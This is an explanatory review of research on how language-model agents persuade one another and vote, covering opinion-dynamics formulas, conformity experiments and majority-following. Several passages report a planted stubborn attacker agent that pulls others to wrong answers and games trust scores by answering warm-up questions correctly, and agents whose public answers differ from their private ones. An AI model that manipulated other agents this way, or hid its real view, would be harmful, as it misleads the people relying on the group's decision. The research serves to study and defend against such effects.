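# Persuasion and influence between artificial agents in collective decisions

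## How one agent changes another's position

In collective decision-making by artificial agents, several computer programs settle on one option together. Each agent is a program that holds a position, receives messages and casts a vote. In most recent experiments, the agents run on language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, so they can talk in ordinary sentences before voting and change what the others believe or how they vote. People who build such groups hope that talk will correct mistakes, as they hope it does in juries and committees, but it can also spread mistakes.

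A committee of five agents might have to decide for a company whether to renew its warehouse lease or move to a new warehouse. Each agent starts with a position, meaning whatever it currently favours: an answer ("renew"), a stance, or a probability (70% that renewing is better). An agent's belief is what it takes to be true or best, and its ballot is how it votes. The two usually match, but they can differ. If the five agents answer without communicating and someone counts the answers, the result is a plain vote.

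### Six routes of influence

In the simplest case, an agent updates its position by applying a fixed rule to the positions it receives. If it is 70% sure about renewing, the others average 40%, and it gives both figures equal weight, it ends at 55%. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) uses a counting version of such a rule, which ignores why the others answered as they did. Each agent keeps a score for every possible answer and adds a point for each agent it sees giving that answer, itself included. It then gives each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. If an agent has 3 points for renewing and 2 for moving, then reads one "renew" and four "move", its scores become 4 and 6, and its chance of answering "renew" drops from 60% to 40%.

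An agent can change its position because of how many others hold a different one, as when a fifth agent joins four that already agree. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* by showing language-model agents four peer answers and controlling how many were correct. The agents were right 5.6% of the time when no peer was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. The first correct answer raised accuracy by about 8 points, while the second, which split the peers evenly, raised it by another 47. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also reports that how often agents switch answers appears to correlate with how many others agree with them.

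An argument offers a reason, often built from facts the listener already has. For example, an agent might argue that the new site's lower rent does not cover the cost of longer delivery routes. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reasons matter apart from answers by separating the reasoning in peer messages from the final answers. On one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the reasoning alone moved the reader about twice as far towards the peer's side as the answer alone did.

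Evidence gives the listener a fact it lacked. For example, an agent that has read an inspection report on the old warehouse's roof passes it on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes ideal deliberation as this kind of sharing. If one voter draws on one source, another on a second, and a third on both, then after they talk all three draw on both, which leaves them better informed but also more alike.

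A trade changes an agent's vote without changing its belief. Suppose the committee must also choose a delivery fleet. An agent that cares mostly about the fleet votes for the warehouse move, against its own view, and in return another agent votes its way on the fleet. Neither agent learns anything about warehouses from the trade. *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (Jones, 2024) sets out a model in which each voter's valuations of the two issues are fixed at the start and trades don't change them. Evidence does change an agent's belief, but it changes the vote only if the agent votes as it believes.

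An agent can plan its move from a model of the listener. If it knows that a colleague worries about delivery times, for example, it can talk only about those. *How to Change a Group's Collective Decision?*, by Hazon, Lin and Kraus, gives a numerical example. An automated agent runs a vote on energy settings among nine people in an office, sees every ballot, and wants the thriftiest of four options to win. The voting rule (the Borda rule) gives an option 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. The most wasteful option leads the thriftiest by 16 points to 15. Two people rank the thriftiest option third and the most wasteful one last, so the agent suggests that they move the thriftiest up to second. It doesn't need to argue about energy, because the rankings show that both people would prefer the new outcome. They accept, and the thriftiest option wins by 17 to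 16.

Real messages mix these routes. For example, "Three of us have checked, and the roof leaks" contains a head count, a report of evidence and the start of an argument. This mixing is why many experiments use messages with only one component.

### When belief and ballot come apart

An agent can change its vote without changing its private preference. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told each agent that it privately preferred an apple to a banana as a room decoration, that the colleagues it had asked preferred the banana, and that it must now vote. The question had no right answer. In four of six models, agents sided with their colleagues more often when the ballot carried their name than when it was anonymous. Adding the name had little effect on a fifth model, GPT-5.1, but adding that the vote would affect a later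 evaluation had a strong effect. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) describes discussions among 20 agents, 16 of them privately opposed to the group's norm. Across eight models, agents conformed in 64% to 94% of cases.

In both experiments the researchers wrote the private view into the prompt, so it may not have been a belief at all. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) instead examined the models' internal activity. They used questions with an unspoken middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The agent first answers correctly, then scripted peers all assert the same wrong capital, such as Rome, and some agents adopt it. The researchers decoded this activity at the second answer to see whether the middle step, Spain, was still present. In three of four models, it was present clearly more often than an unrelated country, by a large margin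 in one model and a modest margin in two. In the fourth, the trace was negligible until the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer. Ni and Zou call this a represented premise, not a belief, but it shows that an agent can state the majority's answer while still computing a step that leads to a different one.

An agent can also adopt a position privately without endorsing it publicly, which is easier to miss than the reverse. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for sixteen rounds, with up to three planted agents repeating a false answer. After every round, they asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call that the others could not see. With three planted agents, the ordinary ones gave the false answer privately in 51.6% of turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%, so a forecast of a secret ballot based on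 the transcript would have been badly wrong. With no planted agents, only 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer. The false answers also persisted when the researchers asked for the agent's own view rather than a report of the discussion.

### The vote that influence has to beat

Whether influence helps depends on what the group would have done without it. The classical result here is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785, which concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters are right or wrong independently of one another, then the majority in an odd-sized group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and the probability approaches one.

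With five agents that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or all five are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five right: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

If five agents vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, 17 such agents would pass 80%, whereas agents that are right only 51% of the time would need a group of 1,771. Majority voting lowers accuracy when each agent is right less than half the time. Five agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time.

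If five agents are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, each agent is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is right only when the copied agent is, so the group's accuracy falls to 60%. Influence can therefore lower a group's accuracy by about 8 points without making any member less accurate. A discussion that brings all five to a single answer matches the independent vote only if that answer is right 68.3% of the time. Real debates can come close to full copying. Batra and colleagues estimate that after twelve rounds, three agents had the error-correcting value of barely more than one independent voter.

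Voters who never communicate may still share evidence, concepts or methods, and then they tend to make the same mistakes. In the experiments of Hao and colleagues, one copy of GPT-4o scored 75.1% on an exam-style test, and a vote among five copies that answered separately scored 76.2%. Five independent agents of that accuracy would have reached about 90%. The fair benchmark for influence is therefore the accuracy of the same agents' vote without discussion, which may be well below the theorem's figure.

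### Debate and its control

Most experiments use multi-agent debate. In Choi and colleagues' description, each agent first answers the question separately. In each round that follows, every agent receives the question again with the previous answers of the agents it can see, and all agents revise their answers at the same time. After a set number of rounds, the group votes and the most frequent answer wins. A plain vote is the special case with zero rounds. Designs differ mainly in which answers each agent sees. Every agent may read all the others' answers or only those of a few neighbours, or a central agent may collect the answers and write the next one.

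Comparing debate only with a single agent overstates the benefit of debate, so it also matters how debate compares with a plain vote. Over seven tests, Choi and colleagues found that one agent running on the small model Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate among five agents averaged 73.8%, and a plain vote among five agents averaged 76.9%.

Individual changes of answer are just as easy to misread, since language models often change an answer simply because someone asks them again. If an agent answers "renew", reads four peers who favour moving, and then answers "move", the peers may not have caused the change. Hao and colleagues took 1,040 exam questions on which their five agents had disagreed and asked each agent to reconsider alone. The agents changed 37% of their answers. When they saw their peers' bare answers instead, they changed 47%, and more than half of those changes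 came from agents that had also changed their answer to the same question when alone.

A reflection control separates the effect of peers from the effect of reconsidering by having agents reconsider for the same number of rounds without seeing their peers. Batra and colleagues give each agent the debate message without the other agents' responses, and count only the difference between the two runs as the effect of communication. Hao and colleagues apply a stricter test to each agent. They count a switch as conformity only if the agent kept its answer when reconsidering alone but moved to a peer's answer when it saw the peers' answers. This happened in 29.3% of the cases in which the agent had kept its answer alone. Peers therefore do have an effect, but a smaller one than the raw changes suggest.

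The control has to match the debate closely because the wording of the request matters. On a second exam, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when given a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. The differences between models are even larger. In the reconsider-alone run on the first exam, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed about 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus about 74%. A debate prompt is also longer than a reflection prompt, and length alone might lead a model to change its answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, therefore add a second control, in which agents read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. They acknowledge that an agent may pick up useful arithmetic from this reasoning, but the control helps separate the effect of what peers wrote about the question from the effect of more text.

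A group's apparent gain from debate can disappear when debate is compared with the reflection control. Over all 4,900 of Hao and colleagues' questions, the plain vote scored 76.22%, while the vote after reflection and the vote after a round of debate with full reasoning both scored 77.35%. Compared with reflection, debate turned 107 wrong group answers right and 107 right ones wrong.

### Two standards for a good decision

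All these figures measure accuracy, which presupposes a right answer. The question of whether the warehouse roof leaks has one, but the question of whose journey to work should grow longer may not. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2012) distinguish two views of the purpose of voting. In the first, one option is better than the others before anyone votes, and each ballot is a noisy estimate of which one it is. In the second, voters want different things, and voting is a way to find a compromise that maximises their combined welfare.

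Artificial agents face both questions with correct answers and questions where people want different outcomes. Grandi (2018), in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice*, proposes "voting avatars", programs that would debate and vote on behalf of individual citizens. These programs would often represent people whose interests conflict, so influence among them has to be scored by what the agents, or the people they represent, gain and lose, rather than by accuracy.

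Jones measures the group's welfare as the sum of its members' utilities. Each agent assigns a proposal a value between −1 and 1, and receives that value if the proposal passes or the negative of that value if it fails. Suppose two agents value a proposal at 0.9 each and three value it at −0.2 each. A plain vote rejects the proposal by three to two, and the group's welfare is −1.2. If some influence reverses the result, welfare rises to +1.2, but the three reluctant agents each drop from 0.2 to −0.2, so individual gains and losses need to be reported alongside the total.

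Many decisions contain both kinds of question, so how we judge an agent's influence depends on the standard we apply. In the office vote on energy settings, the automated agent succeeded if the thriftiest option won. Five of the nine people, including both whom the agent approached, prefer that option to the wasteful one. But in the rankings the nine first submitted, the wasteful option leads by 16 points to 15. If those points roughly measure how well an option suits the voters, the agent's suggestion left the group as a whole slightly worse off.

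## Agents with a fixed degree of persuadability

An agent that moves from 70% to 55% after seeing peers at 40% has taken an average. If every agent does this in every round, the group follows the DeGroot model, which Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each agent i has a position x_i between 0 and 1 and gives each agent j a fixed weight w_ij. The weights an agent gives, including the one it gives itself, add up to 1, and its next position is the weighted average:

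x_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, state that a group of agents with fixed persuadability reaches consensus when influence can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own current position. Without the second condition, two agents that each copied only the other would swap positions forever.

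The final position is a weighted average of the starting positions, and an agent's weight in it is called its centrality. An agent is central if others give it weight, and more so if those others are central too. Suppose three agents estimate the probability that renewing the warehouse lease is better, and start at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. If they weight everyone equally, all three reach 0.5 after one round. If the 0.9 agent is in the middle, it weights all three equally, while each of the others splits its weight evenly between itself and the middle agent. The middle agent's starting position then counts for 3/7 and the others' for 2/7 each, so the group settles at 0.56 and renews the lease. With the 0.1 agent in the middle, the group settles at 0.44 and moves, although the three starting positions are the same.

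### Stubbornness as a source of power

In the DeGroot model, agents have no lasting attachment to where they began. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added one in 1990:

x_i(t+1) = s_i Σ_j w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − s_i) x_i(0)

Here s_i is the agent's persuadability. When it is 1, the formula reduces to the DeGroot model, and when it is 0, the agent never changes its position. Between these values, each agent settles on a compromise between its starting position and what it hears from others. Unless they all started with the same position, such agents usually end up closer together but still disagree.

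The table shows where the three agents end up if they weight everyone equally, themselves included.

| Persuadability of the agents starting at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 | Final positions | Final average | Weight of the third agent's start in that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | one third |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.5 | one third |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1 | all of it |
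| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.1 | 0.4 | one half |

When the third agent is fully stubborn and the other two are fully persuadable, those two move to 0.5 in the first round, then to 0.37, then to 0.28. Their distance from the third agent's position of 0.1 shrinks by a third each round. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in general, one agent that never moves eventually brings every fully persuadable agent connected to it to its own starting position. This happens even if the stubborn agent is incompetent, and giving it little weight only slows the process.

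If the other two have persuadability 0.5, they keep part of their own views. Call the final group average m. The first agent ends at 0.5m + 0.45, the second at 0.5m + 0.25 and the third at 0.1. The average of these three must be m, so m = 0.4, and the first two agents end at 0.65 and 0.45. The average has fallen by only 0.1, but that is enough to change the vote. Before the discussion, renewing and moving were tied at one vote each, with the second agent undecided at 0.5. That agent now favours moving, which wins by two votes to one.

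With equal weights, each agent's starting position counts in the final average in proportion to its stubbornness, 1 − s_i. This rule covers every row of the table except the first, where no agent is stubborn. A fully stubborn agent counts twice as much as an agent with persuadability 0.5, and ten times as much as one with persuadability 0.9. A more stubborn agent therefore has more influence on the final average, whether or not it is right.

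Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, call these weights social power and describe when the weights make a group more accurate. They treat each starting position as an independent estimate that is right on average but has some random error. After discussion, the group's average estimate is still right on average, but its variance changes. The new variance is the sum of the agents' error variances, each multiplied by the square of that agent's social power.

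For three equally accurate agents with powers of one quarter, one quarter and one half, the variance of the group's estimate is 0.375 times that of a single agent's, compared with 0.333 for a simple average. The stubborn agent's extra power would improve the group's estimate only if that agent's error variance were below 70% of each other agent's. The group's estimate is most accurate when each agent's power is inversely proportional to its error variance, so stubbornness helps when the stubborn agents are the accurate ones.

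### Fits to conversations between language models

Whether these formulas describe language-model agents has to be tested by experiment, because the agents don't calculate weighted averages when they read each other's messages. Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four to eight agents on six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B. The agents answered multiple-choice questions about common sense and about which software tool suits a task. The researchers instructed one agent in each group to defend a wrong answer throughout. In every round, each agent reported a probability for each option, and the researchers afterwards fitted a version of the Friedkin-Johnsen formula to these reports.

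The formula fit closely, with an R² between 0.85 and 0.98 depending on the model and question set. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When the researchers fitted the formula to the rounds up to the seventh and used it to predict rounds eight to ten, R² was between 0.77 and 0.97. These later rounds are easier to predict because the groups usually settled in fewer than ten rounds.

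The formula also predicted where a stubborn attacker does the most damage. The researchers took questions that all the ordinary agents answered correctly when no attacker was present, and counted how many of those agents the attacker moved from a right answer to a wrong one. In groups of six, the attacker succeeded in 65% of cases when it was at the centre of a star, where the others heard only from it. It succeeded in 33% when all the agents heard from one another, and in 24% when it was at the edge of the star and could reach the others only through the central agent. Larger groups generally resisted better, as did groups whose ordinary agents were prompted to be more stubborn and persuasive. These prompts did little for the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B.

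Reducing the weight other agents give an attacker also helps, as long as the attacker can't regain it. Abedini and colleagues gave each agent a trust score based on ten warm-up questions and attached the score to its messages. For GPT-5 mini, this cut the attacker's success rate from 19% to 2%. But an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly succeeded 83% of the time, because its messages carried a high score. Updating the scores on a random fifth of the later questions reduced this to 35%, still above the 19% without trust scores.

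*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates persuadability without an attacker. Five copies of one model discussed a fictional person named Noah for 20 rounds, starting from five stances between strongly positive and strongly negative. A separate program scored the sentiment of each message. Across five models, average persuadability ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o mini to 0.98 for Mistral Large. Under the equal-weights rule, a fully stubborn agent would count about 6 times as much as another agent in its group with a persuadability of 0.82, and about 48 times as much as one with 0.98.

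The quality of the fit varied widely. For DeepSeek V3, the summed error was 0.009 under the DeGroot model and 0.11 under the Friedkin-Johnsen model, and for Mistral Large it was 1.10 and 1.65. The simpler DeGroot model has the smaller errors because the two models were fitted to different conversations. In the Friedkin-Johnsen runs, the prompt also kept each agent's first message in view. The estimates are also less certain than they appear, because the method infers about 20 separate weights from a discussion among five agents. When He and colleagues put one copy of each language model in a mixed group, GPT-4o mini's persuadability rose to almost 1 and Mistral Large's fell to 0.86, the lowest in the group. The persuadability figure therefore seems to describe an agent in a particular conversation rather than a fixed trait of its underlying model.

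Simulations that assume moderate persuadability can underestimate the influence of a stubborn minority. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) ran 50 agents on Llama 3.2 for ten rounds, with opinions on a scale from −2 to +2. Up to ten agents held +2 throughout, and the others started between −1 and +1. On AI safety regulation, ten stubborn agents moved the others by 1.49 points on average, while a Friedkin-Johnsen simulation gave a shift of 0.47 with persuadability set at 0.5, a value the researchers chose rather than fitted. To produce the observed shift, the Friedkin-Johnsen formula would need a persuadability of about 0.93, which is within the range He and colleagues estimated.

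On the other three topics (vaccine mandates, immigration and climate policy), however, opinions rose by 0.66 to 0.78 points even in groups with no stubborn minority. Agents that start around zero and only average each other's positions should stay around zero, so averaging alone does not explain the rise.

### The pull of the model's own view

Yazici and colleagues found the same drift in longer discussions. Twenty agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged messages for 80 rounds about topics such as Bitcoin, veganism and remote work, with prompts that told each agent how much weight to give its own view. The DeGroot model predicted the speed of agreement well. The number of rounds it took for disagreement to halve closely matched the value calculated from the network. But the model failed to predict what the agents would agree on. Its forecasts of the final position were off by 0.32 on a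 scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy in classifying final opinions as for, neutral or against was 32%, compared with 33% for guessing. Groups could turn against Bitcoin even when most agents had started in favour, and discussions of veganism drifted in its favour.

Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured how much each possible influence contributes to agents' opinions. They ran networks of 30 agents on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The agents discussed climate change, vaccines and gun control, with opinions scored from −1 to +1. To the Friedkin-Johnsen formula they added a bias term, which pulls every agent towards one shared opinion b regardless of its peers' opinions. They also added a preference for like-minded peers, which gives a neighbour less weight the further its opinion is from the agent's own. They then tested each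 version on discussions they had not used for fitting.

The bias term improved the predictions most, reducing the accumulated error in the group's predicted average opinion by 81% to 88% for Llama 3.1 and by 56% to 66% for Qwen3. It also helped for Gemma 3, except on climate change, where the simpler formula already fitted. The preference for like-minded peers changed the error by a few percent at most. Attachment to the starting opinion made almost no difference, and its weight never exceeded 0.04, even though the prompts repeatedly reminded agents of their assigned stance.

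Under these weights, the starting opinions have little effect on the result. With the values fitted for Llama 3.1 on gun control, a group that started in full disagreement (−1) would end at about 0.63, and one that started in full agreement (+1) would end at about 0.87. On several topics, a formula with no peer influence predicted the group's opinions as well as any other. Probine and colleagues caution that the bias term b may also include effects of the prompts and of the program that scores opinions, so it is not necessarily the model's own opinion.

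If agents drift in this way, a stubborn minority may have less power than the classical formula predicts. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) revise a stated probability after hearing one peer's, then used the measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. Making 10% of the agents stubborn defenders of the correct answer moved the final average by at most 0.15. But in the simulated Llama-3.1-8B populations, it reduced the share of runs that reached consensus from 100% to zero.

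Differences in setup probably explain much of why this result appears to contradict that of Abedini and colleagues. In Dhayalkar's simulation, each agent hears one random neighbour per round, so it hears a stubborn agent in only about one round in ten, and each message is a percentage in fixed wording. In Abedini's groups of six, the stubborn agent argues for its answer in every round, and in two of the three arrangements every other agent hears it directly. The simulation also uses much smaller models.

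Drift can also lead a group to a false belief that no stubborn agent promotes. In Dhayalkar's simulations, populations based on four of the eight models ended up believing common falsehoods, such as that goldfish have a three-second memory. Real groups of 12 agents on two of these models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, ended up assigning false claims average probabilities of 0.73 and 0.79. Changing who talked to whom moved the final probability on false claims by at most 0.11 for any one model, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

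### Hidden anchors

In the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen formulas, every new position is an average of current and starting positions, with no negative weights, so no agent can move outside the range of the starting positions. If three agents start at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, none of them can ever reach 0.75.

Language-model agents can break this limit and move outside the range of the group's starting beliefs. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three agents diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms. Each agent gave probabilities for its top five candidates, then revised them over five rounds, each time reading one neighbour's previous answer. In one run on Llama-3.1-70B, the agents began with nearly identical beliefs, and the probability of the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Over 30 runs per model, at least one agent's probability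 for the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside the group's starting range in 77% of runs on Llama, 27% on gpt-oss-20b and 23% on Qwen3-32B.

Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, a position b_i that pulls the agent at every step and need not match anything the agent has said:

x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + α (x_j(t) − x_i(t)) + β_i (b_i − x_i(t))

Here α is the pull of the neighbour j and β_i the pull of the anchor. Suppose all three agents start at 0.60, each has an anchor at 0.95, and β is 0.35, close to the average values the researchers estimated. The agents agree, so they don't pull on each other, but each closes 35% of the distance to its anchor per round. Their positions move from 0.60 to 0.72, then to 0.80, and reach 0.91 after five rounds. If each agent's anchor is its starting position, the formula becomes a Friedkin-Johnsen model and no agent can leave the starting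 range. The bias term in Probine's study works the same way, except that all agents share one b.

The anchor formula has an extra free number for every agent, so it will always fit past data better than simpler models. Pokharel and Dantu therefore fitted it to two runs of each case and used it to predict the changes in a third. For Llama, it scored an R² of 0.44, against about 0.05 for the DeGroot and Friedkin-Johnsen models. For Qwen, it scored 0.08 and the simpler models 0.10. For gpt-oss, it scored −0.94, which is worse than always predicting the average change. The researchers acknowledge that the case for anchors rests mainly on Llama, and that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than finding them inside the model.

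The scores of 0.05 are far below the 0.85 to 0.98 that Abedini and colleagues report for the same kind of formula, but the two studies score different things. Pokharel and Dantu score only the changes in position, while Abedini and colleagues compare predicted and actual positions, which is easier because positions often change little between rounds. Abedini's groups also contained an agent that pushed hard in one direction, so the kind of influence that the formula describes caused much of the movement.

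Dhayalkar found that even in a single exchange with one peer, 22% to 68% of revised probabilities, depending on the model, fell outside the range between the agent's previous figure and its peer's. Much of this may not be a response to the peer, since the models also changed their figures when they received no peer message. The share falls to 4% to 38% when counting only revisions that left the range in the direction opposite to the model's drift without a peer message. When the two figures were at least 0.30 apart, 5% to 24% of revisions moved away from the peer's figure, which would require giving it a negative weight.

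If an anchor acts on agents regardless of what their peers say, it should also act when they have no peers. A reflection control, in which agents reconsider their answers alone, would test this directly, because agents with a strong anchor should still drift towards it. A rise in confidence also doesn't mean that an answer is better. In Pokharel and Dantu's experiment, Llama's agents moved the most, but their final average favoured the correct disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

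### Setting persuadability from outside

A language model's own drift can override the persuadability that a designer wants, so one response is to store the belief outside the model. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, store each agent's belief as two running totals, one for each side of a question. The belief is the first total divided by the sum of both. A language model turns this belief into a spoken comment. When another agent hears the comment, a second language model call rates from 0 to 1 how strongly it supports the first side. The listener adds the rating to its first total and one minus the rating to its second.

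The larger an agent's starting totals, the more stubborn it is. An agent that starts with 2 on each side and hears a comment rated 0.9 moves to 2.9 and 2.1, so its belief rises from 0.50 to 0.58. If it starts with 16 on each side, the same comment raises its belief only to 0.51. After each comment, the evidence an agent has gathered fades by 30%, but its starting totals do not. Without this fading, new evidence would accumulate until it outweighed any starting view and the whole group agreed. In the long run, the fading makes the agent behave like a Friedkin-Johnsen agent whose persuadability is 1 / (1 + 0.3κ), where κ is the sum of its starting totals. A κ of 1 gives a persuadability of 0.77, and a κ of 16 gives 0.17.

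Akbar and colleagues ran groups of 20 such agents on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Scout, debating whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads. When they mixed stubborn and persuadable agents, the final beliefs matched the Friedkin-Johnsen predictions with an R² of 0.93 to 0.99. They also estimated each group's κ from the conversation by comparing how far listeners moved with the speakers' actual beliefs. For seven settings between 0.5 and 32, the estimates were in the right order on all four models but generally too low, with a setting of 32 estimated at 25 to 30. Because the updating rule was fixed in advance, these results show that agents can convey beliefs to one another in ordinary sentences with little loss, but not that language models would update this way on their own.

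Small communication errors can add up when no agent is stubborn. Groups of almost fully persuadable agents started with an average belief of 0.50 and should have stayed there. They did on GPT-5.4, but the average fell to 0.15 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to 0.01 on Llama 4 Scout. It fell because listeners recorded beliefs as slightly lower than speakers held them. On Claude, for example, listeners recorded a belief of 0.35 as 0.24. Persuadable agents took on this error again in every round, while stubborn agents kept it from accumulating by returning to their starting positions. A little stubbornness can therefore protect a group from communication errors as well as from an attacker.

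In the belief layer, when Akbar and colleagues increased the share of immovable agents from 5% to 40%, the other agents' average belief rose smoothly, with no tipping point at which a slightly larger minority suddenly carried the group. They prove that their rule with fixed persuadability can't produce one because each comment's effect is proportional to its weight. A tipping point requires agents whose response grows out of proportion to the number of peers on one side, and majority force measures how strongly an agent responds to that number.

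## Following the majority

When agents follow a majority out of proportion to its size, a small lead can grow until almost the whole group agrees. Experiments on this effect leave out arguments. Each agent starts with one of two options. At every step, one randomly chosen agent sees a list of the other agents' current choices and chooses again, with no memory of earlier steps. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia ran this experiment on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families in *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*. *Science Advances* published the study in August 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024. The options were arbitrary letters because the models prefer a word like "yes" to "no" strongly enough to distort the results.

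### Majority force and its threshold

A single curve fits the agents' choices. If m is the share of peers choosing option A minus the share choosing option B, the chance that the agent chooses A is:

P(A) = ½ [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero. The majority force, β, sets how sharply the agent responds to the lead m, and at β = 0 the agent chooses at random. The bias, h, is positive if the agent leans towards A and negative if it leans towards B. In the experiment with letters, the researchers kept h close to zero by randomly swapping the two letters.

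Suppose h is zero and 60% of a large group favour renewing the warehouse lease, so m is 0.2. If each agent copied one random peer, it would choose renewal with a probability of 60%, and on average the majority would neither grow nor shrink. With β = 0.8, an agent chooses renewal with a probability of only 58%. If all the agents chose again each round by the same rule, support would fall to 58%, 56% and 55%, and the group would end up evenly split. With β = 1.5, the probability is 65%, and support rises over the following rounds to 71%, 77% and 84% before levelling off at about 93%.

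The threshold is β = 1. Near an even split, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so each round multiplies a small lead by β. The lead grows if β is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Because the curve flattens, a growing lead levels off where m = tanh(βm). For β = 1.5 that is m = 0.86, or 93% against 7%. Either option can win, and if the group starts evenly split, chance decides which. Physicists use the same equation, the Curie-Weiss model, to describe how the atoms in a magnet align.

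### Agreement in large groups

Passing the threshold gives a group a lasting majority, but not unanimity. At β = 1.5, about 7% of agents hold the minority option at any time. Ten agents will often all agree, but a group of 1,000 will have about 70 dissenters. In a unanimous group, an agent that chooses again switches to the other option with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents reaches unanimity easily only if this probability is at most about 1/N, so β must be at least ½ ln N. This minimum is about 1.2 for 10 agents, 2.0 for 50 and 3.5 for 1,000. Below it, the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with the size of the group.

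De Marzo and colleagues found that β falls as the group grows, so each model has a critical size beyond which its agents almost never all agree. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports limits of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. The AlphaGalileo press release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* compares these limits with Dunbar's number, the 150 to 200 people with whom a person can supposedly socialise without rigid rules. The comparison is loose because these agents only read a list, while people keep such groups together through relationships and shared goals.

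A group larger than its critical size can still be nearly unanimous. For 80 agents, the required β is about 2.2, and at that value the formula gives a majority of almost 99%. Such a group would rarely be unanimous, but any vote would produce a decisive majority.

The task in the experiment had no correct answer, so the experiment measured whether agents can agree, not whether they decide well. Agreement is all that matters for some decisions, such as choosing a shared file format when any format will do. For most decisions, it also matters which option the agents choose.

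### Conformity against the agents' own preference

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) replaced the letters with 100 pairs of real positions, such as gun control and gun rights, or cats and dogs. The bias h matters here because the majority may favour one position while the agents lean towards the other.

An agent with majority force β = 2 and bias h = 0.2 towards A chooses A 69% of the time when its peers are evenly split, but only 8% of the time when 90% of them support B. A group that starts with 90% support for B therefore stays with B, with about 94% support. If support for B falls below the tipping point of about 72%, the group usually returns to A. At β = 2, a majority for the disfavoured option can last only if the bias is smaller than 0.27. A stronger majority force raises this limit, to 0.43 at β = 3.

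In experiments with 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always moved towards gender self-identification. When 70% of agents started with biological sex classification, some groups settled on each position, and when 90% did, nearly all groups stayed with it. Groups on the same model choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always returned to renewable energy, because the model's bias was too strong for a majority for fossil fuels to last. Groups running on Llama 3.1 8B always returned to gender self-identification, whatever the starting majority.

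From the fitted values of β and h, the researchers calculated that a disfavoured majority could last on more than 60% of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then started groups with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side, using 20 pairs for each of nine models. The formula correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed on that side from those on which they returned to the favoured side.

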